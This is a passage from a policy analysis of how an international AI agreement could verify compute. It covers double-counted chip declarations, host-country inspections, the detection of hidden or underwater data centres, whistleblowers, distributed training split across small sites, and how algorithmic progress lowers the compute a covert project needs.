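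A verifier who adds up declarations can count the same chips twice. Suppose Microsoft declares 100,000 chips as their owner and OpenAI declares the same 100,000 as their user. The declared total would then be 100,000 chips too high, which is enough to conceal an undeclared cluster of that size. Both declarations therefore need serial numbers or some other way to identify each chip.

Double reporting, in which both the owner and the user of computing power declare it, makes an omission riskier when the two are independent. It achieves little when the developer controls the provider, because one person can then decide what both declarations leave out. A host country that shelters a developer could also undermine double reporting by exempting its cloud firms from the duty to report, perhaps on grounds of national security.

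### Agreements with host countries

A host country can order the cloud firms on its territory to keep tenant records, and can let inspectors into their buildings. Most hosts have little to gain from another country's secret training run, and they want to keep receiving chips. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. BIS can also blacklist the firms involved.

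These threats mostly concern future supply. A data centre that misses the February deadline likewise faces "future export restrictions", which would not remove the chips it already has. A host with enough chips for one covert project could decide that the project, or the payment for it, is worth more than the next shipment.

Chip accounting can still limit how much computing power a host like that might be hiding. Suppose factory and sales records show that 400,000 H100e went to the country, and inspectors can connect 330,000 of them to identified users. Other governments should assume that the remaining 70,000 could belong to a covert project. Any smuggled chips would add to that figure. Publishing it would still give the host a reason to open its records, since each tenant it identifies would lower the figure and the suspicion.

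If the developer owns the provider but the host is honest, a host agreement is probably the best remedy. The host's inspectors can demand the provider's contracts, read its electricity meter and question its staff without the developer's permission.

The United States and China would both need such help. OpenAI has agreed to take dedicated capacity in Malaysia, so Chinese officials would want to know what it runs there, just as American officials want to know what Chinese tenants run. Malaysia is unlikely to satisfy both governments if it reports to only one, so an agreement would probably need an international body to receive the records.

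## Whether a hidden data centre can be found

A count may show that 100,000 H100e are missing, but someone still has to find them. In one place, they would form a large industrial plant that draws about 140 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Outsiders can observe some of this without the owner's permission, but the site would look similar to many other industrial plants, especially if the owner disguised it.

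### Construction

Construction is the easiest stage to see from space, because it changes a large area of ground over many months. At a Google site in Nebraska, workers began clearing the land in November 2021 and the first building was running by April 2024, 29 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. A covert project that needed a new building would be exposed for much longer than the 90 days of a training run.

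Satellite images of a data centre under construction show the cleared land, then the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and finally the cooling and electrical equipment. Images from before the roof goes on can suggest where the server racks will stand. But until the cooling equipment arrives, a data hall can look much like a warehouse. A smaller cluster may also fit into an existing building, which leaves no construction to see.

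A verifier can infer very little from secrecy about a building's owner. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects as "famously secretive" and mentions that Meta used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Developers have commercial reasons to hide their plans from rivals, so a verifier who treated every anonymous building site as suspicious would have hundreds to investigate in the United States alone.

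Satellites can photograph the entrance to a site inside a mountain, but not the interior. In 2021, Iran was building a centrifuge hall inside a mountain at Natanz, and analysts at the research centre CISAC used software to track the construction workers. Defense One (2021) reported that the analysts estimated the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion. They knew where to look because the hall was just south of Iran's existing nuclear plant.

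### Power and waste heat

A data centre has to get rid of about as much heat as the electricity it uses, and most of its cooling equipment stands outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this equipment changes with cluster size, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the data centre.

| Cluster (H100e) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
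|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior.

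Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. They base this on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides a cluster, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would have about 2,000 false alarms to check. If only 5% of those buildings drew power steadily day and night, electricity records would cut the list to about 100. These figures are invented, but they show how much a second source of information helps, even if it could not identify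 the cluster by itself.

AI clusters also resemble many other facilities in electricity records. They tend to draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. The average is half the load of the 100,000-chip cluster, and some sites use as much as 500 megawatts. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government running a covert project would be unlikely to allow.

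A site with its own power plant may not appear in the utility's records, but the plant can be visible from above. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks and large air intakes that analysts can count. This evidence is weaker if the site is beside a factory or power station that would be expected to generate electricity anyway.

Heat can also show whether a finished building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building. The rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so the company concluded the building was not yet running. However, a drone has to fly nearby, and a government can close its airspace. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-metre resolution. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful signs of data-centre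 activity, but leaves testing this to future research.

All these signs weaken as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first three buildings at Omaha has 79 megawatts of computing equipment. The first held about 40,000 H100e when it opened in 2024, and the third added about 111,000 in 2026. At the third building's efficiency, 100,000 H100e need about 71 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, and a 10-megawatt site could hold 14,000.

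### Equipment orders, network traffic and vibration

A data centre needs transformers, generators, chillers and networking equipment as well as AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden site. An order for 100 megawatts of chillers and generators from a firm with no known factory would be worth asking about, though a single order for generators is weak evidence because hospitals and factories buy them too. As with chip sales, this method works best when the suspected government does not control the suppliers.

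Network traffic is of limited use for finding a hidden data centre. Training moves enormous amounts of data, but mostly between chips inside the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to see only modest, intermittent traffic, such as downloads of datasets and uploads of saved models. Many ordinary businesses produce that much, and an operator can cut the cluster off from outside networks.

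Fans, compressors and transformers also make the ground vibrate and give off sound and radio waves. Sensors placed nearby can pick these up even from an underground site. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular hill, but cannot be used to search a mountain range. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss this method only qualitatively and do not estimate the smallest cluster it could detect.

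### How well open-source trackers do

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public effort to find large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers usually start with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and for buildings like those at the company's other sites. They found an Amazon data centre in Madison County, Mississippi, this way after reading that Amazon was building there.

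Analysts look for three features together: cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators beside the building; and a substation connecting the site to the grid. Local permits often give more detail, because diesel generators pollute the air and owners usually need permission to install them. An air-quality permit may list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes plans of the whole site.

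To estimate power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans and floor area. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. They then calculate

power of the computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. If a site has 30 chillers that can each remove 4 megawatts of heat, and the overhead is 1.2, the computing equipment uses about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies that figure by a further factor, typically 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole site.

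Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power consumption to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The number of chips is harder to estimate. The 100 megawatts in the example would support about 51,000 H100e at the efficiency of Omaha's first building, or 141,000 at that of its third. Epoch AI narrows this range by checking which chips the company was buying at the time, but such purchase records may not exist for a covert project.

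Estimates from the cooling model have been wrong even at sites that nobody was hiding. Researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

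Epoch AI's database included about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 it included 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the world has 50 million H100e, the central estimate leaves 27 million at sites outside the database. Much of that compute is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large, new sites and until recently covered mainly the United States. This gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a determined search would miss, but it shows that nobody outside government has a complete map.

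The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two known sites. One was the 100-megawatt Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, built by Khazna. An image from May 2024 showed two construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identified the future building as a data centre. Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had started, and an image from the day before supported this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was still only nearing completion in August.

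The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst compared a new substation with a similar one nearby and correctly inferred that it could supply about 150 megawatts. Images also helped check a legal obligation. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

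Both owners had announced their projects, and Colossus already appeared in public utility records. Success at these sites shows that analysts can check an owner's statements about a known building, but it is weak evidence that they could find one its owner has disguised. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. Images also do not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative, although the site's owner and location are well known.

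### Data centres under water

Underwater data centres are the only type of hidden site with a detailed published feasibility study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network equipment would bring the total to around 150 megawatts, with a plausible upper figure of 200.

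Existing underwater data centres are much smaller than a frontier cluster. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan and plans to have 100. For a frontier cluster, Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each. Nobody has independently verified an underwater capsule that powerful. The capsules would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

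Power and cooling would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry more than a gigawatt and seawater is an excellent coolant. Wiring the chips together would be harder, because the connections are dense and many have to be short, but Teague and colleagues think a determined state could solve that problem too.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a large data centre underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land can unplug a faulty network connection, clean it and put it back. In a sealed capsule, faulty equipment generally stays out of use until a ship retrieves the capsule. Filling the capsule with nitrogen may protect the chips, but it does not prevent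 failures in the optical links. A state could install many spare chips and connections, at great expense, and would probably still face long delays.

Natick's low failure rate is weak evidence that an underwater frontier cluster would work. Natick's servers contained no AI chips, and a failed server did not interrupt the others. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to work together, so one bad connection can stop many chips that still work.

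Teague and colleagues then examined three ways to detect such a cluster.

**Thermal sensing** would probably fail in open coastal water, where the heat would disperse before it reached the surface. The resulting change would usually be smaller than the natural variation in sea temperature, about 0.3 to 0.5°C in relatively stable waters. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of 5,900 megawatts and releases its heat at the surface. Calm water is different. If 150 megawatts warmed a current 300 metres wide and 35 metres deep, moving at half a centimetre per second, the temperature would rise by

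150 million watts ÷ (4.18 million × 0.005 × 300 × 35) ≈ 0.7°C,

where 4.18 million is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of fresh water by one degree. In summer, when only the top layer mixes, the rise could reach 2.4°C. A lake or sheltered inlet would therefore be a poor hiding place.

**Acoustic sensing** is somewhat more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect the cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the loudness they assume could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. The microphone would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would then have to survey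 the seabed with sonar to confirm the source. An agreement would need to allow such surveys explicitly, and a government that refused them would attract suspicion.

**Satellite imaging** cannot detect the capsules once they are in place. It works better during construction, because the project needs unusual ships and factories. There are about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure hulls similar to those of the capsules. Radar satellites can spot ships through cloud, and analysts can compare the images with the ships' tracking signals. This would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, but repeated visits by repair ships might still reveal the site.

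Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater cluster is possible but unlikely. A site underground or in an ordinary industrial building would be easier to maintain, and its deliveries and workers would attract less attention than a fleet of specialised ships. A land site might be easier to detect once it was running, but they think the easier construction would probably outweigh this. They made detailed calculations only for the underwater case, so the comparison rests on their judgement. The study gives good reason to worry less about the seabed, but it does not estimate how often a verifier's searches on land would succeed.

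### Whistleblowers, defectors and intelligence services

Someone who has worked at a hidden site can tell inspectors where it is and what its chips are doing, information that satellites cannot provide. Intelligence services supplied many of the first leads on secret nuclear facilities, and defectors helped inspectors in Iraq. An AI project also needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known models.

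| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined contributors differently, and OpenAI's count excludes Microsoft staff. The lists probably also leave out many people who would know something about a secret cluster, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. But a covert project could copy published methods, so it might need fewer researchers than the companies that developed them.

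Suppose each of 300 people has an independent 0.5% chance of informing a foreign verifier during the project. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

With 50 people, the chance of a leak would be 22%. With 300 people, but with surveillance and threats cutting each person's chance of leaking to 0.05%, it would be 14%. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, which frightened colleagues are unlikely to do. It still shows why a large staff does not guarantee a leak. A government that can watch its employees, choose loyal ones and punish their families may offset the effect of having hundreds of them.

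An agreement could make informing safer. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of the claims their employer has made to the verifier, so that they can recognise false ones. Employees would also meet verifiers regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off only the suspected informants. Rewards and anonymous channels could also help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and sting operations to catch researchers or chip owners willing to join a covert project.

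These measures would work best where the government wants to catch its own companies breaking the rules. If the government runs the project, it may agree to the meetings but keep the people who know about the cluster off the staff lists. An asylum offer doesn't need the government's consent, but the informant still has to leave the country, perhaps with children.

Verifiers can also interview staff who do not intend to blow the whistle, and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests funding research into lie detection to make such interviews more reliable. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. A secret police force, for example, could use a reliable lie detector to find whistleblowers.

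Intelligence services can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the suspected government's cooperation, though their targets will try to stop them. Public data can't show how well whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would perform. Baker and colleagues warn that a hidden project could involve fewer people as AI takes over more engineering work. It would still need people to lead it and look after the buildings.

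Human sources and satellites can reinforce each other. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplementary method because a state could evade them, but evading them would probably involve more people who might reveal the data centre.

### How likely is detection?

Several writers, including Scott Alexander, think a large cluster would be hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as "costly to conceal", although in the context of their vulnerability to attack. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but they don't think a verifier could rule it out with full confidence.

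Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, partly because they have smaller sites in mind. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site of that size, along with any unusual cooling equipment. Around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts could also supply enough power for such a cluster, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use. Inspectors who visited every data centre would mostly find ordinary servers, and governments would object to inspections of sites that run classified networks.

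Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training project, though not easily. The United States, for example, has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory and use the search for buildings as a supplement.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If several intelligence services were looking for a single site with 100,000 H100e, they would probably find it, because its construction, power supply or staff could reveal it. Satellites and power records would be much less likely to reveal a site with 5,000 H100e, and 20 such sites would have the same total computing power. How much those sites could do depends on whether they can train one model together.

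Neither side has measured how often a search would miss a disguised site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have not investigated concealment enough, and Scher and Thiergart judge that a capable government could hide a small cluster. A government could get some evidence by asking its own analysts to find sensitive data centres that it already runs, without telling them the locations. It could then count how many they find and how many other buildings they wrongly flag.

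## Whether training can be split among many small sites

A verifier cannot watch every computer, so monitoring rules apply only to clusters above a certain size. A covert project could use distributed training, in which several distant clusters train one model together over ordinary networks. If that worked well enough, the project would not need any site large enough for the rules to apply.

### Where the rules draw the line

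Limits on cluster size vary widely. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a US order in force from 2023 to January 2025 targeted clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft agreement sets its limit at 16 H100s.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a limit that ordinary people would never break by accident, but that was low enough to stop anyone from joining unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. Almost no internet connection outside a data centre is that fast, and the drafters thought slower ones were impractical for training.

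The draft therefore forbids distributed training over the internet, but the ban is hard to enforce when each site is too small to require reporting. An owner whose site was discovered could also deny that it was part of a larger operation.

Rented chips raise the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud firms to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. Each firm sees only its own part, so the firms would have to share records to detect the full run.

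### Why distance matters less than it did

Chips in a training run normally share each small change to the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Developers therefore put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

The same procedure would be far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take roughly 5,000 years.

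With newer methods, sites exchange data less often and send less each time. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site has its own copy of the model and can make up to 500 updates before the sites average their results. Developers can also compress what they send. According to Rahman, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026) achieved 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. If both savings applied in full to the model in Epoch AI's example, the 5,000 years would shrink to about 25 days, though nobody has demonstrated this at that size.

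These methods waste some compute, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites divides it by 1.5 again, a run on 100 sites needs about 2.5 times as much compute as a run on one, and a run on 10,000 sites needs six times as much. Larger models seem to lose less.

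### The largest distributed runs so far

Rahman names Covenant-72B, from March 2026, as the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods. *Agora* (2026) describes a later run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model over 40 days. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a comparable model trained in one place. Epoch AI listed an older run, INTELLECT-1, among the largest at the end of 2025.

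| Distributed run | Parameters | Total FLOP | How many times larger GPT-6 Astra's run was |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 17,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 39,000 |

The Pluralis-8B total is an estimate from the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text.

The gap is smaller for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Each used at most 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B's run, and many used far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

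At the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B is no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 internet runs, so growth may have slowed.

Epoch AI expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, because it thinks developers can largely overcome slow connections. Volunteer projects and small companies face that obstacle, but a government that already had 100,000 hidden H100e would not. The small size of public runs is therefore only weak evidence about what such a government could do.

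Large companies are also improving the methods for their own reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google version that keeps running when some of the hardware fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training at one site.

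Companies want to combine data centres because one location may not have enough power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) describes this pressure on the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Sites that large would be easy to see, so such a run would not defeat monitoring by itself. But the research behind it could help people split training among much smaller sites.

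### What very small sites would cost

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do in about two years using sites with at most 16 H100 equivalents each, connected at 100 megabits per second.

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run that gives equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
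| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower for the larger runs partly because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

The number of chips needed rises steeply with the size of the run. The 4,706 sites in the last row would hold about 75,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster, about 3,900 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same two years and would produce a better model. A well-enforced limit of 16 chips per site would therefore make a run of that size require about 19 times as many chips. The limit would do little to stop a run just above 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, because such a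 run needs only two sites.

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency estimates used models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman applies the estimates to runs with as many as 250 times more copies. Under a more pessimistic assumption about compression, the useful compute from 2,000 sites falls by about half. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good text, which may not be true for the largest runs. Better methods could instead make training across many sites more efficient than estimated.

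A covert project that wanted a frontier model would have good reason to use medium-sized sites. A site with 1,000 chips could easily hold a whole copy of the model, and the project would need far fewer sites than if it used small ones. Each site would exceed the MIRI draft's limit, but this would matter only if someone found the sites.

### The chance of finding one site among many

A cluster of 100,000 H100e split among 100 sites needs about 1.3 to 1.5 megawatts per site, which is hard to distinguish from the load of a hospital or a small factory. If splitting the run makes it 2.5 times less efficient, the project could still do the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is more compute than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed.

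Each extra site is another chance to get caught. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of discovery during the run, an invented figure. The chance that somebody finds at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

This result is very sensitive to the chance of detection at each site. At 0.5% per site, the result would be 39%. A run that lasted two years instead of 90 days would also give inspectors and informants much more time to detect it.

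The sites' chances of discovery are unlikely to be independent, however, because one security service would probably design the cover stories, choose the staff and arrange the purchases for all of them. Suppose the service is equally likely to have done this well, giving each site a 0.2% chance of discovery, or badly, giving each a 3.8% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance of finding at least one site falls from 87% to 58%. Splitting a cluster would then make discovery less likely if a single large site had more than a 58% chance of being found.

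Finding one site would not stop the run, because the project would lose only 1% of its chips and methods like Google's can continue without them. The find would be useful mainly for what it revealed about the other 99. Serial numbers could lead to other chips from the same purchase, and a technician may have worked at several locations. A careful project would minimize such links, though that would take more staff and suppliers.

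The size limit also affects what inspectors can do next. An unregistered site with 1,000 H100e already breaks the MIRI draft's rule, but at a site with 16 H100e, inspectors would have to prove that the chips had been working with chips at other sites. Rahman doubts that they could always prove this.

### MIRI's argument that the operation would be caught

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret under its agreement. Governments would first find and register most existing chips, leaving few for a covert project. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them could report what they saw. Inspectors could also visit sites at random or on suspicion, and might find evidence connecting one site to the others.

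MIRI also added a memory limit to its draft. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could stay below the 16-chip limit on speed and still hold a large model. The new rule covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI says this forces a covert project to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles its cost. Rahman's later paper puts the added cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

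The argument is strongest for large runs by private companies. MIRI assumes tens of thousands of sites, but Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 4,706 and a run of 10^25 FLOP only 34. Two sites would be enough to break the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, and the sites in Rahman's example already comply with the memory limit. An operation with so few sites might not need an outside technician.

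Rahman's own ratings also show how much depends on who is cheating.

| Measure | Effectiveness against companies and other private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
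| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

No measure gets a high rating against a state. Rahman thinks the recommended measures would work in combination but gives no probability. A state that controls its own police, chip records and site access could weaken several of them at once.

Finding the chips is probably the most important step in MIRI's argument, as well as the first, because an inefficient split run needs more chips than a run on a single cluster. But even the 75,000 H100s in Rahman's largest example are only about 0.15% of today's world stock, so the chip register would have to be extremely accurate.

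Random inspections would add little. Suppose the 4,706 sites were hidden among a million similar buildings, and inspectors made 18 visits a year, the rate Rahman gives for American and Russian nuclear inspections of each other. They would have about an 8% chance of visiting at least one of the sites in a year. If there were only 100 sites, the chance would be about 0.2%. Inspectors would need leads, as they did with undeclared nuclear facilities.

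### What a lower size limit would cost

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could lower the limit if distributed training improved, but warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. The present limit is 16 H100s, or two standard servers. A limit of four would cover every such server and many research workstations.

If 1% of the world's AI compute, or 500,000 H100e, is in clusters of 4 to 16 H100e, averaging 10, the lower limit would add 50,000 clusters to the register. Most would belong to universities, hospitals and small companies that have never trained a large model. Owners might only have to fill in a form each year, but inspectors would need a right to visit, and some owners would have medical or commercial data to protect.

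The lower limit could be worth that trouble against a frontier run, since it would multiply the number of sites needed and make training less efficient. It would achieve much less against a run of 10^24 FLOP, which might then need around eight sites instead of two.

Governments could instead cap internet speeds. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP on tiny sites would cost $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, compared with $31 million at 100 megabits per second. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a 10-megabit cap would slow nearly everyone. Monitoring traffic would be less disruptive but probably ineffective, because most traffic is encrypted and a small site needs no more capacity than an ordinary household.

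Even a fixed limit becomes more intrusive as chips improve. Rahman considers the MIRI draft's limits a low burden because common research machines fall below them. That is true of a server with eight H100s, but one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s and would already need registering. Raising the limit would spare its owner from registering it, but would also let a covert project put more computing power at each unregistered site.

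## How much hidden computing power would matter

Nuclear inspectors use a fixed threshold of 8 kg for plutonium because the amount a bomb needs hardly changes. An AI agreement has no such threshold for chips. A verifier who cannot account for 100,000 H100e needs to know whether that is a tolerable error or enough for a rival to take the lead. The answer changes as algorithms improve and the rest of the world buys more chips.

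### A significant quantity of compute

A significant quantity of compute would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that could do serious damage before other countries could respond. For a single training run, the number is

chips needed = training compute ÷ (useful FLOP per chip per second × seconds available).

On the assumptions used earlier, matching GPT-6 Astra's run would take about 79,000 H100s running for a year, or 320,000 running for 90 days. If inspectors reliably exposed covert projects within 90 days, an agreement could tolerate four times as many missing chips as it could if they needed a year.

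The training compute to put into the formula depends on what a government fears. If it fears a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold is an absolute amount of compute, but if it fears a rival getting ahead, the threshold is a share of what the leading developers use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* put the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025, when a cluster of 100,000 was 1% of the total. A cluster of that size is now about 0.2%. It can still train any model it could have trained in 2025, but it has much less chance of keeping up with the leading developers.

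Overtaking the frontier also takes more than one training run. Developers use chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. A stock of chips that could, in a year, train a model as good as today's best might therefore be far too small to produce next year's best.

### How better algorithms shrink the cluster

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors imagines a covert project that makes "an OOM or two" (one or two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 to 100) of algorithmic progress over roughly a decade. That progress would have the following effect on the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra over one year.

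| Algorithmic improvement | Training compute | H100s needed for a year | Power | Share of today's world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 110 MW | 0.16% |
| 10-fold | 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 11 MW | 0.016% |
| 100-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 1.1 MW | 0.0016% |

The cluster in the first row is a large industrial site. The second is near the size below which a data centre may not be recognisable in satellite images, and the third uses about as much power as a hospital. A chip count accurate to 0.1% would reveal the missing chips for the first cluster, but not for either of the others.

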